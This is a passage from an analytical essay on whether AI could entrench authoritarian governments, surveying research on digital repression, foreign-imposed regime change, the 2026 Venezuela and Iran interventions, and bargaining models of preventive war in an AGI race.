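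Fear also makes the data that AI learns from less reliable. People who expect punishment stop writing what they think, so the data contains few examples of dissent and the AI becomes worse at recognising it. Eddie Yang, a researcher at Purdue University, calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract reproduced by *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship, and found that the AI censored less accurately when there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell furthest in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they believed, and adding more data did not easily fix the problem.

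A modern language model may have less of this problem, since its training data includes criticism of governments from all over the world. It could recognise dissent, but not necessarily identify which silent citizens agree with it. Amodei imagines an AI that can infer this from innocent conversations. Nobody knows how well that would work on people who realise an AI is listening.

People also adapt to surveillance. Roberts describes a game of cat and mouse in which dissidents learn what the government can see and avoid it, and the government then watches more closely. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a game-theory model based on the same idea, in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do. On a visit to China, Pan noticed that most women outdoors wore sun masks that hid nearly the whole face. She attributed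 this mainly to vanity, but the masks also defeat facial recognition. This contest could end if one side's tools became good enough, and citizens would have a better chance if they had capable AI of their own.

### What researchers have measured

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government. The four economists used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which the police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

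When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because the police buy more AI where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather. When unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help to predict whether people will also protest nearby. If police AI works, such weather should matter less in places that have already bought a lot of it. Leaving out the other terms, the main estimate was

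unrest = 0.92·W − 0.23·W·A

Here W is how favourable the weather is to unrest and A is the stock of police AI, both measured in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI (A = 0), the effect of the weather is 0.92. Where A is 1, the effect falls by a quarter, to 0.69. A similar increase in AI and surveillance cameras together cut the effect by about half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools suppressed unrest. The last result makes it less likely that police AI only appeared to suppress unrest because places with more AI were better governed.

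This is good evidence that facial recognition helped the police, but it has limits. The economists could treat the weather as random, but not the stock of AI. Their main estimate of AI's effect is fairly imprecise, though it becomes more precise when they account for differences in population. Three quarters of the weather's effect remained. The episodes also included demands and threats, not only protests. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

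Two of their other findings fit the theory of entrenchment. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Repression also helped the AI industry. In the two years after winning a first security contract that followed unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts awarded after one round of unrest could therefore help fund better tools for suppressing the next.

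Frantz and colleagues measured digital repression in dictatorships worldwide, using an index built from expert ratings of six practices, including social media censorship, internet filtering and shutdowns. They compared each country with itself over time and found that more digital repression in one year lowered the risk of protest in the next. In Cambodia, for example, the government tightened its control of the internet after a disputed election, and protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, although the government had also used brute force.

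The link with survival was much weaker. Dictatorships with more digital repression lasted slightly longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Governments that used more of it also tortured and imprisoned more people, so digital repression appears to have added to physical repression rather than replaced it.

The same three scholars calculated that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but has lasted nearly 25 since then, according to Democracy Digest. Digital tools may have contributed. But coups also became rarer, and many fragile Cold War regimes had already disappeared, which raised the average because the remaining ones were sturdier.

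A more recent survey, *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), reports that the average digital repression score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Feldstein and Joshi attribute much of the rise to AI, which lets security forces search messages, bank records and drone footage quickly and is becoming cheap enough for poorer states. The average includes democracies, and the United States and Italy were among the countries whose scores rose.

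Feldstein and Joshi also stress that activists use the same technologies. Young protesters with smartphones forced out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh, and exposure of corruption helped Hungarian voters remove a powerful incumbent. These cases show that digital repression has not ended political change, but social media played a larger role in them than AI did, and none of these countries was as closed as China.

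All of these studies are about older technology, mainly facial recognition and control of the internet. No one has measured what happens when a government can use AI to read and understand every private message, or send machines to make arrests. The studies make it plausible that AI will strengthen dictatorships, but they cannot show whether the effect will level off or keep growing.

### Rule that outlasts its rulers

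The argument for permanence therefore rests on theory. The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of it in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He observed that rebels had rarely overthrown totalitarian governments. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died and leaders with other ideas took over. Technology could prevent such softening by letting rulers live much longer or identify disloyal successors. Caplan most feared a totalitarian world government, which would have no freer countries to compete with. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of one arising within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand.

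In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) explain how AGI could solve the succession problem. A government could store a detailed description of its values digitally, keep copies in many places and correct any errors. AGI systems could then interpret and carry out those values. Unlike human officials, these systems would not age, die or gradually change their beliefs. Such an institution could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate, intelligent action would interrupt it. Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

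They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. The exception for intelligent action is also very important, because other countries could take such action. A dictatorship with perfect copies of its constitution could still lose a war or an economic contest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes the same condition, suggesting that a global government's constitution might last extremely long "without competition from other states". For China or any other single country, lock-in would require either dominance over its rivals or a lasting arrangement in which they leave it alone.

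The theory also assumes that the AI reliably does what its makers intend, and that some ruler wants such a system. A dictator may like the idea of ruling through an AI after his death, but his heirs would have to obey it, so they have strong reason to stop him from building it.

Even people who take lock-in seriously disagree about how solid the argument is. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, a writer who believes that AI could make this century uniquely important lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". By contrast, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than one-in-three chance that AI progress will begin to accelerate explosively within ten years, and predicts that several ways of making institutions last will arrive soon afterwards.

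### How much AI is enough?

Patel's example of a North Korea with a weak model raises the question of how good a government's AI must be to control its own population, which comparisons between national AI industries don't answer. The AI needs to be good compared with what citizens have, which may be nothing, whereas winning a war takes AI that is good compared with the enemy's. A model several years behind the best could therefore still be adequate for domestic control.

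A government would need more advanced AI for some tasks than for others. Today's models are probably good enough to list people who complain about the government in their messages, if the state can collect the messages and has the chips to process them. Arresting those people without police requires large numbers of reliable robots. Running the country without its workers, so that strikes no longer matter, requires something close to the advanced AI that Amodei describes. A poor dictatorship might manage the first task but never the other two.

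North Korea also shows that a government may need little AI to repress its people. It had the highest digital repression score in the index that Frantz and her colleagues built, despite having no significant AI industry. A weak model might help it watch its own officials, but it is hard to tell how much this would add to methods that already work. AI could make a bigger difference to a moderately repressive state that cannot afford a secret police on the scale of East Germany's, which had about one spy for every 66 citizens.

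Dictatorships can import AI instead of building their own. Pan points out that if they depend on Chinese or American models, the supplier can cut them off. But many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter them, and nobody can withdraw a copy that is already running on a government's own computers. That copy will become outdated, but it may still be good enough to read citizens' mail.

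### Harder to remove or impossible to remove

Most of this evidence suggests that AI makes authoritarian governments harder to remove, not that it makes them impossible to remove. Simple arithmetic shows how large the difference is. If a government has the same chance h of falling each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, and it lasts 1/h years on average.

| Chance of falling each year | Average duration | Chance of surviving a century |
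|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.003% |
| 4% | 25 years | 1.7% |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |

The first two rows roughly match the typical dictatorship before and after 2000, if we treat those durations as averages. Even if AI cut a dictatorship's yearly risk of ending to a quarter of its recent level, the average dictatorship would still end after a century.

Authoritarian rule can be permanent only if the annual risk of the government falling keeps shrinking towards zero. Suppose the risk starts at 4 per cent and halves every ten years as the government's AI improves. The chance that the government never falls is then about 44 per cent. If the risk instead stops shrinking at any level above zero, the government will eventually fall. An interventionist who claims that AI would make authoritarian rule permanent is therefore claiming that the risk will approach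 zero, and a study showing that AI has reduced protests by a quarter cannot establish that.

Whether rulers still behave as if they could fall is a better test of permanence than how long their governments last, since no one can tell from watching a dictatorship for twenty years whether it will last a hundred years or forever. If rulers keep purging generals, maintaining rival security services and offering privileges to engineers, they evidently think that people can still remove them. A sudden retreat in the face of protest, like the end of zero-covid, is evidence of the same belief.

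Signs that AI was making authoritarian rule permanent would include a ruler's death that sets off no struggle among his heirs, or a government that dismisses most of its soldiers and police and remains secure. It would be especially worrying if such a government then survived an economic collapse or a lost war without making concessions. Surveillance that stayed accurate when a crisis changed what people were willing to say would answer Yang's objection. If a heavily automated dictatorship fell, that would show that AI at that level does not make removal impossible, though a later government with better AI might still make its rule permanent.

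The signs so far suggest that AI makes authoritarian rule harder to end rather than impossible to end. China's leaders still purge senior officers and rely on human police. But the most convincing evidence that ending such rule had become impossible would appear only after a government stopped needing those people, when it would be too late to act. Interventionists can fairly say that this is a reason not to wait for proof, though it also means they are asking others to risk war based on a forecast.

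## What happens when outsiders remove a government

Interventionists want to act before anyone can prove that AI has made a dictatorship permanent. Acting that early makes sense only if outsiders can remove a government and something better takes its place. Political scientists have compared past attempts, and the results are mostly poor. But nearly all the targets were far weaker than China, and none of the governments that fell had nuclear weapons.

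### Two centuries of imposed regime change

Alexander Downes, a political scientist at George Washington University, has assembled about 120 cases of outsiders removing a government between 1816 and 2008, according to a review from PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, quotes the definition from an earlier version of this data. A case counts if one government removes another country's effective leader by force or coercion and the country remains formally sovereign. This definition excludes annexations and failed attempts but includes foreign-backed coups, such as those in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973.

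In a summary of his book *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2022) reports that an imposed regime change more than doubles the probability of a civil war over the next ten years. He used data on every country in every year of the period he studied. He also found that leaders installed by outsiders were more likely than other leaders to lose power violently.

Relations with the intervening country did not improve on average either. Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, studied pairs of states between 1816 and 2000 and counted their militarised disputes, which range from threats and displays of force to war. The results depend heavily on what the intervener did:

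| What the intervener did | Civil war in the next ten years | Disputes with the intervener |
|---|---|---|
| Installed a new leader only | Risk more than triples | More |
| Installed a leader and built new institutions | Risk rises by less | No clear change |
| Restored the previous leader | No effect | Fewer |

Covert regime changes of every type led to more disputes.

Hashimoto (2017), in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, doubts the figures on disputes. The estimated increases are only 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year, and many are fragile, so he thinks it reasonable to conclude that regime change has almost no effect on conflict between the two countries. Over ten years, however, those increases would add up to a roughly 5 to 18 per cent chance of at least one additional dispute.

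Hashimoto's more serious objection is that states do not choose their targets at random. A government that overthrows another has usually quarrelled with it for years, and the two might well have clashed again whoever was in charge. Downes and O'Rourke adjusted for nine or ten other influences on conflict, but these predicted conflict poorly. They also had no list of failed overt attempts, which are probably numerous, so their results for overt interventions cover only those that removed the leader.

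Hashimoto also cites more favourable findings, some of them his own. When the winners of twentieth-century wars imposed new rulers and institutions on the losers, peace between them lasted much longer. When the winner only installed a puppet, the benefit tended to fade as leaders changed on either side.

### Why installed governments fail

One of Downes's two explanations for the failures is that an invasion can cause the defeated army to scatter, leaving armed men all over the country or just across the border. Iraqi soldiers went home with their weapons in 2003, and the American occupation authority then formally dissolved the army. Many Taliban fighters crossed into Pakistan after 2001. In both countries, enemies of the new government had armed men with whom to start an insurgency, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

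His other explanation is that an installed leader has to satisfy both the foreign government that put him in office and the people he governs. They usually want different things, and either may be able to remove him. He risks a revolt if he sides with the foreign government and a conflict with that government if he sides with his public. Laurent Kabila came to power in Congo in 1997 with the help of Rwandan troops. Congolese resented the troops, so he ordered them out in 1998, and within days Rwanda backed a rebellion against him. The war that followed drew in several other African states.

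Outsiders who remove only the ruler leave the dictatorship's police, courts and officials in place, and the new ruler can use them as the old one did. If they dismantle these institutions too, they have to build replacements, and in the meantime someone must still collect taxes, pay soldiers and keep the electricity on. The occupiers of Iraq dismissed many experienced officials for having belonged to Saddam Hussein's party, and the ministries worked badly for years.

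### When democracy follows

In *Forced to Be Free?*, Downes and Monten examined seventy regime changes imposed in the twentieth century to find out when democracy follows. Their policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that the targets gained little democracy on average compared with similar states that outsiders had left alone, and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Democracies did no better than autocracies at spreading democracy this way, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

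Comparing targets with similar states matters because interveners tend to choose hard cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of poor, divided dictatorships become democracies in any decade, compared with 30 per cent of rich, united ones. If outsiders intervene only in the poor, divided ones and 5 per cent of those become democracies, the targets will democratise less often than the average dictatorship, so intervention will look harmful even though it made no difference. Downes and Monten therefore matched each target with countries that had similar domestic conditions.

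Peceny notes that active efforts to build democratic institutions had a strong positive association with democracy in the full data set of 6,618 observations. Among the matched cases, the association was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. Building institutions may therefore help, but the evidence is inconclusive.

Peceny also thinks the choice of cases could affect the results. The data leave out civil war settlements that outsiders helped to impose, as in Bosnia, and countries such as El Salvador, where the United States pushed an allied government to liberalise without deposing its leader. Including these might make intervention look more successful. But the data also leave out failures, such as the American-backed rebellion in Angola, and Peceny suspects the added successes and failures would roughly cancel out.

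Regime change was most likely to succeed in countries that were economically developed, socially and ethnically homogeneous, and had some previous experience of democracy. Elections did not make up for the lack of these conditions. Regime change also went well when it restored an earlier democracy, as in France, Belgium and the Netherlands after the German occupation. Downes and Monten point out that these cases are little evidence of whether outsiders can create a democracy where none existed.

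The poor states that are easiest to overthrow, such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, are therefore the least likely to become democratic afterwards. Downes and Monten estimate that the Iraq war killed about 4,500 American military personnel and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost over $4.5 trillion, including interest and care for veterans. Ten years after the invasion, Iraq was barely more democratic than before.

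### Germany and Japan after 1945

Supporters of intervention often cite West Germany and Japan, which became stable democracies under Allied occupation. Downes and Monten attribute this partly to conditions the occupiers did not create. Both countries had industrialised economies and little ethnic or linguistic diversity, and both had held competitive elections before their dictatorships, Germany under the Weimar Republic and Japan in the 1920s.

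Most of the usual causes of failure were also absent in Germany and Japan. The German and Japanese armies surrendered as organised forces, and the emperor told Japanese soldiers to stop fighting, so no large insurgency followed. Because they feared the Soviet Union, many West Germans and Japanese had reason to want roughly what the US government wanted, which spared their leaders the worst of the conflict between satisfying it and satisfying their own citizens. In Japan, the Americans governed through the existing ministries and did not have to build a state from nothing. The occupiers also stayed for years and spent heavily on recovery.

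Germany and Japan were great powers, so they are more relevant to China than Guatemala or Grenada. But removing their governments took a world war that killed more than 60 million people, and the Allies fought it because Germany and Japan had attacked other countries. These cases are hardly an argument for starting a war to prevent a future danger.

### Covert operations in the Cold War

Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, used archives and newly declassified files to identify 64 covert and six overt American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. Her book *Covert Regime Change* found that only 39 per cent of the covert operations replaced the targeted leader (discussed in Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, *Roundtable 13-3*, 2021).

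Overt operations should succeed more often because they can use larger forces and longer preparation. SoBrief's *Covert Regime Change*, an online summary of the book, gives their success rate as 66 per cent. That is four of only six attempts, and if one of the four had failed, the rate would have been half. The covert figure is more reliable. Downes and O'Rourke's worldwide list for 1816 to 2000, which Hashimoto cites, has 25 successful covert attempts and 32 failures, a success rate of 44 per cent.

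Covert operations worked best against weak democracies allied with the United States, which were not its most dangerous opponents. Even when the operations succeeded, they brought the United States few benefits. Over the next decade, the new governments were no less likely to have a militarised dispute with it than governments it had never tried to overthrow. They also did not vote with it more often at the United Nations or trade with it more.

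Governments that survived a US attempt to remove them were considerably more likely to clash with the United States later, and their policies moved further from what it wanted. Civil wars and mass killings were also more common in the targeted countries, especially where the attempt had failed. Some of this may be selection, because the United States targeted governments it already had trouble with. The pattern still supports the assumption that a failed attempt can make entrenchment more likely, which is used in the calculation from the case for early displacement.

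That calculation started from a 20 per cent chance that an intervention would prevent entrenchment. O'Rourke's higher figure of 39 per cent measures only whether the leader fell. Interveners often install another autocrat, who could also use AI to entrench himself. If only a quarter of the new governments posed no such risk, an attempt would have about a 10 per cent chance of preventing entrenchment. With the other starting figures unchanged, intervening would then be better than doing nothing only if a great war were less than about 0.3 times as bad as permanent entrenchment, compared with 0.6 in the original calculation.

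American leaders kept using this method even though it usually failed. Joshua Rovner suggests that leaders may try plans that are unlikely to work when they expect to escape blame. If he is right, secrecy encourages bad risks, which is a reason to be cautious about Amodei's wish to let intelligence services weaken autocracies from the inside.

### Venezuela without Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him to the United States. Venezuela's interior minister said about 100 people had died. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president under American pressure.

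After Maduro's capture, his government largely stayed in power. In late October, his successor, Rodríguez, promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date, and argued that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state deeply could lead the transition (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026). The presidential election still had no date in early December, although Rodríguez now describes Maduro's capture as the start of a transformation (Lopez, *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start*, 2026).

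In Venezuela, outsiders replaced the leader and left the institutions alone, which is the kind of change Downes found most dangerous. But the army did not break up, so one of his causes of civil war is missing. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still lists the generals among the country's main power holders.

Rodríguez more clearly faces the problem of two masters, because she has to satisfy Washington, which controls the sanctions, without losing the generals' support. She also needs foreign goodwill to get money. *Venezuela Unveils Three-Phase Recovery Plan* (Lopez, 2026) describes her programme for rebuilding after earthquakes and restructuring $237.5 billion of external debt. These pressures could push her towards an election or give her reasons to keep postponing one.

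Less than a year has passed since the raid, while Downes's studies follow countries for ten years. So far the raid has shown that the United States can quickly seize a weak state's president, but it has not given Venezuelans a government they can vote out, which is what an interventionist worried about entrenchment would need.

### Iran after Khamenei

The United States and Israel made a much larger attempt to remove a government when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iranians had been protesting since late December, and the security forces had killed thousands of them. David Barnea, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, planned to use air strikes and assassinations to set off a popular revolt. The director of the CIA called the Israeli plan "farcical", but President Trump went ahead with the attack.

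The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had ruled since 1989. Trump told Iranians, "When we are finished, take over your government." Weeks later, no large uprising had begun. Trump acknowledged that unarmed people were reluctant to face security forces who might machine-gun them. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, had also told his supporters to stay home until he gave a final call, so the absence of a revolt is an imperfect measure of how many Iranians wanted one.

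Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP report from June, said that nobody had seen him in public, but that he had issued about a dozen written messages repeating his father's confrontational ideology. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026) cites former Iranian and Israeli intelligence officials who think the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, may now dominate that group.

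The Islamic Republic survived the strikes, its own institutions chose the new leader, and its security forces may have gained power. Trump has still argued that killing so many leaders was itself regime change. That might meet a literal reading of the definition in Downes and Monten's data, because foreigners removed Iran's effective leader by force and the country is still sovereign. But the plan had been to produce a friendlier government, as in Venezuela, and Trump conceded that the strikes had killed many of the people who might have led one.

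American aims shifted during the war. Trump said in June that he had "never cared about regime change", then in September called on Iranians to rise up again. A ceasefire in April and an agreement in June failed to hold, and the wider conflict was still going on in December.

Estimates of the death toll in Iran range from about 3,400 (the United Nations humanitarian office) to 7,650 (the human rights group Hengaw). Lebanon's health ministry reports nearly 4,400 deaths there, and estimates for the whole region range from about 9,000 to more than 15,000. The Pentagon put American military spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November. Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record, which raised fuel prices for people far from the fighting.

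### What AI-enabled targeting changed

AI made the bombing of Iran faster. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Human analysts working alone would have struggled to prepare so many. That speed is an advantage for a planner hoping to paralyse a government before it can react.

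Speed did not make the information correct. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

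The system reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. He has argued that democracies should use AI for defence within limits. It is hard to see how a company can help keep a customer within those limits without knowing how the customer uses its product.

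Faster targeting also did not solve the political problem. AI helped the attackers find buildings and people, but the protesters still had no weapons, no foreign army was ready to hold Tehran, and there was no acceptable successor. In March the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that "You can't do revolutions from the air" and that there had to be a ground component as well. The attempt to bring down Iran's government has used AI more heavily than any before it, but it has not yet succeeded. The government may still fall, and if it does, the war will be partly responsible.

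### Applying the record to a nuclear-armed great power

No outside power has ever removed the government of a nuclear-armed state. The success rates above come from targets that interveners thought they could beat, such as Guatemala, Congo and Iraq, so those rates probably overstate the chances against China, which can destroy the intervener's cities.

One of O'Rourke's case studies comes closer than the rest to a plot against a nuclear power's government. In the early Cold War, the United States secretly supported resistance to communist rule in Soviet Ukraine and parachuted in agents. Soviet security forces caught most of them, and the resistance collapsed. The operation did not cause a war, which counts against the most alarming predictions about covert action. But it never seriously threatened the government in Moscow, so it is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to a plot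 that was working.

O'Rourke argues that states attempt regime change only where they see a plausible domestic alternative to the government. China has no legal opposition party, and the CCP has prevented any organised rival from forming. Outsiders could perhaps back a faction inside the party, but the faction's leader would then have to satisfy both people at home and a foreign power that many of them distrust.

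Occupying China is out of the question. American forces in Iraq peaked at about 170,000 in 2007, for a population of roughly 28 million. The same ratio in China would require more than eight million soldiers, several times the size of the American military. If the Chinese army broke up as Iraq's did, the scattered weapons could include nuclear warheads. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its warheads were left in Russia and three other countries. Russia recovered the others peacefully, but the governments involved were cooperating and no foreign army had just invaded.

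In one respect, the record gives more reason for hope about China than about most past targets. China has an industrialised economy, and more than nine in ten of its people belong to one ethnic group, so it meets two of Downes and Monten's three conditions for democracy reasonably well. It has very little experience of elected government, the third condition, but Taiwan also had little before it became democratic. If a transition began in China, it might therefore go better than Iraq's did. This is a stronger argument for helping change from within, or waiting for it, than for using force, because the favourable conditions would not survive a great war.

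### Could advanced AI raise the success rate?

Advanced AI could help with some of the problems that earlier attempts ran into. Covert operations have had to stay small to stay secret, but AI agents could translate, plan, write propaganda and break into computers on a large scale without adding many people who might leak the secret. AI could also improve intelligence, which could help identify officers willing to change sides and predict whether their units would follow. After a government fell, AI could keep payrolls and ministries running so that the new rulers did not have to start from nothing.

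Robots might replace occupation troops. A foreign power that policed a country with robots would be ruling people without needing anyone's cooperation, which is what interventionists fear from dictators. It would also have less reason to leave than one whose soldiers want to go home.

AI would do less for a leader who has to satisfy both the foreign government that installed him and his own people, because they want different things. The foreign government could use AI to watch him more closely, which might keep him obedient but would make him more hated at home. The target government would have AI too. Its secret police could find disloyal generals with the same tools foreign spies use, and they also have the generals' bank records and can arrest them. The usefulness of AI to the intervener therefore depends on how far its AI is ahead of the target's, and against China that gap is now a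 matter of months.

A fair test of whether AI had raised the success rate would define success in advance, for instance as a government that is more democratic and still at peace ten years later. It would also count every failed attempt and compare attempts that used advanced AI with attempts against similar governments that did not. Counting targets struck or leaders killed would not be enough. Iran has already lost both targets and leaders on a huge scale.

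Such a test would take a long time. Suppose AI raised the success rate of covert operations from 39 to 60 per cent, where success means only that the leader fell. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 40 attempts to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. At the Cold War pace of 64 attempts in some 40 years, that would take more than 25 years, and most of the targets would again be weak states.

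Individual cases could be informative sooner. It would be striking if a government with loyal, well-armed security forces fell without an invasion, its army stayed together, and the new leader then held and won a free election without foreign troops. So far, Venezuela has met only the second condition, its army staying together, and Iran has met none. Even complete success in a country the size of Venezuela or Iran would not show that anyone could repeat it against a government with nuclear weapons and nearly equal AI.

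## How fear of overthrow could start a war

Most of the governments that outsiders have removed were too weak to do much to stop them. A stronger government that expects to be overthrown can act before anyone tries, and it might attack first. Amodei had this kind of instability in mind when he told Patel how authoritarian countries would react to a commitment to overthrow them. Political scientists have a fairly exact account of when such a fear leads to war.

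### Why governments fight when a bargain would suit both

War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some settlement that would leave both sides better off than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot be trusted to keep a bargain once it grows stronger.

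*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out the second explanation in more detail. Suppose one state is weak now but expects to be much stronger soon. To avoid a war today, it has to offer its rival a good share of whatever they are disputing, both now and in the future. But once it is stronger, it will want to take that share back, and no court or police force can stop it. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has a good chance of winning. Powell found that this happens when the shift in power is large and fast.

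Better information does not solve a commitment problem. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Similarly, a frank American statement that the CCP must go would reduce Beijing's uncertainty but would hardly make war less likely.

### A worked example

Suppose two governments are disputing something worth 1 a year. Each values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so controlling the whole thing forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One government feels threatened. If it goes to war now, it has an even chance of winning everything and loses 1 in the fighting either way, so war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

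If the state keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 this year, plus 0.9 times the value of its position next year. Suppose first that its chance of winning a war falls only slightly, to 0.45. War next year would then be worth 3.5 to it, and a rival wanting to avoid war would have to leave it at least that much. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, which is slightly better than fighting now.

Now suppose that the government's chance of winning a later war falls to 0.05. That war would have a negative expected value, so the government would have to accept whatever the rival left it, perhaps nothing. Peace is then worth only about 1, so the government fights now.

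These figures assume that the rival drives the hardest bargain it can. Powell's method gives the threatened government the best terms that the rival could credibly promise, under which the rival takes only what it could win by fighting:

| Chance of winning next year | Peace on the worst terms | Peace on the best credible terms | War now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.15 | 5.95 | 4 | Peace |
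| 0.05 | 1 | 2.35 | 4 | War |

The results are the same. Powell's general condition for war also confirms them:

δ·M₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

Here δ is 0.9, B is the total value of 10, and M₁ and M₂ are what the rising state and the threatened state could each get by fighting. The left side measures the shift in power. The right side is the surplus the two states save by not fighting, which is 2 if each would lose 1 by fighting. The small decline produces a shift of 0.05, well below the surplus. The large one produces a shift of 3.65, which exceeds the surplus, so no credible offer can prevent war.

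Peace holds even on the worst terms if the threatened government's chance next year stays above about 0.43, and fails even on the best terms if that chance drops below about 0.23. Between those values, much depends on how the two sides bargain.

### What a threat of overthrow adds

A threat of overthrow acts like a larger fall in power, because a government that loses office to a coup or a foreign-backed revolt cannot fight later. If the mild case, in which the chance of winning falls to 0.45, also includes a chance f that the rival topples the government before next year, peace on the worst terms is worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − f) × 3.5. That drops below 4 once f is more than about 5 per cent. On the best terms, f would have to reach about 39 per cent. A plot with little chance of success could therefore start a war between governments that would otherwise have stayed at peace.

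A believable guarantee could restore peace even in the severe case. If the rival promised the threatened government a third of the stakes every year from next year on, peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × (1/3) × 10 = 4, the same as war, and any larger share would make peace better. But if the government sees only an even chance that the rival will keep the promise, and expects nothing otherwise, the rival has to offer two thirds. Below a one-in-three chance, even a promise of everything would be too little. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of real governments, which may be unsure what a dominant United States would do and so need less reassurance to stay out of a preventive war.

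The model also implies that a dictator has good reason to avoid war and wait if AI is about to make him impossible to remove. Democracies are the ones with a reason to act soon, because they are about to lose the chance to remove him. But a policy of removing him before AI protects him would take away his reason to avoid war, since he could no longer count on surviving until then.

Powell describes another route to war that needs no sudden shift. A state may fight because defending itself forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. In the example, suppose the threatened government would keep half the stakes in peacetime, worth 5 in total. If it had to spend more than 0.1 a year guarding against subversion, a war that ended the threat would be the better choice. Rulers also weigh war differently from their citizens, and a war that is terrible for the country may still appeal to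 a ruler who otherwise expects to die in prison.

### RAND's estimate of the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. Their framework, as quoted by Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, has four variables:

1. What kind of shift in power leaders expect.
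2. How well different preventive strategies would work.
3. How much those strategies would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger.

The first variable depends largely on how fast AGI spreads through a country's economy and armed forces. As Mazarr argues, gradual progress gives a country that falls behind less reason to attack. The second and third variables depend partly on how easy data centres are to destroy. Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, recommend dispersing and hardening them. An attacker would also have to believe it could avoid a general war.

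One analysis of three scenarios judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, though it gives no number. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, so the greater danger may come from the country in the lead. For example, an American government that had AGI and wanted to stop China from catching up might well see overthrowing the CCP as a way to do so.

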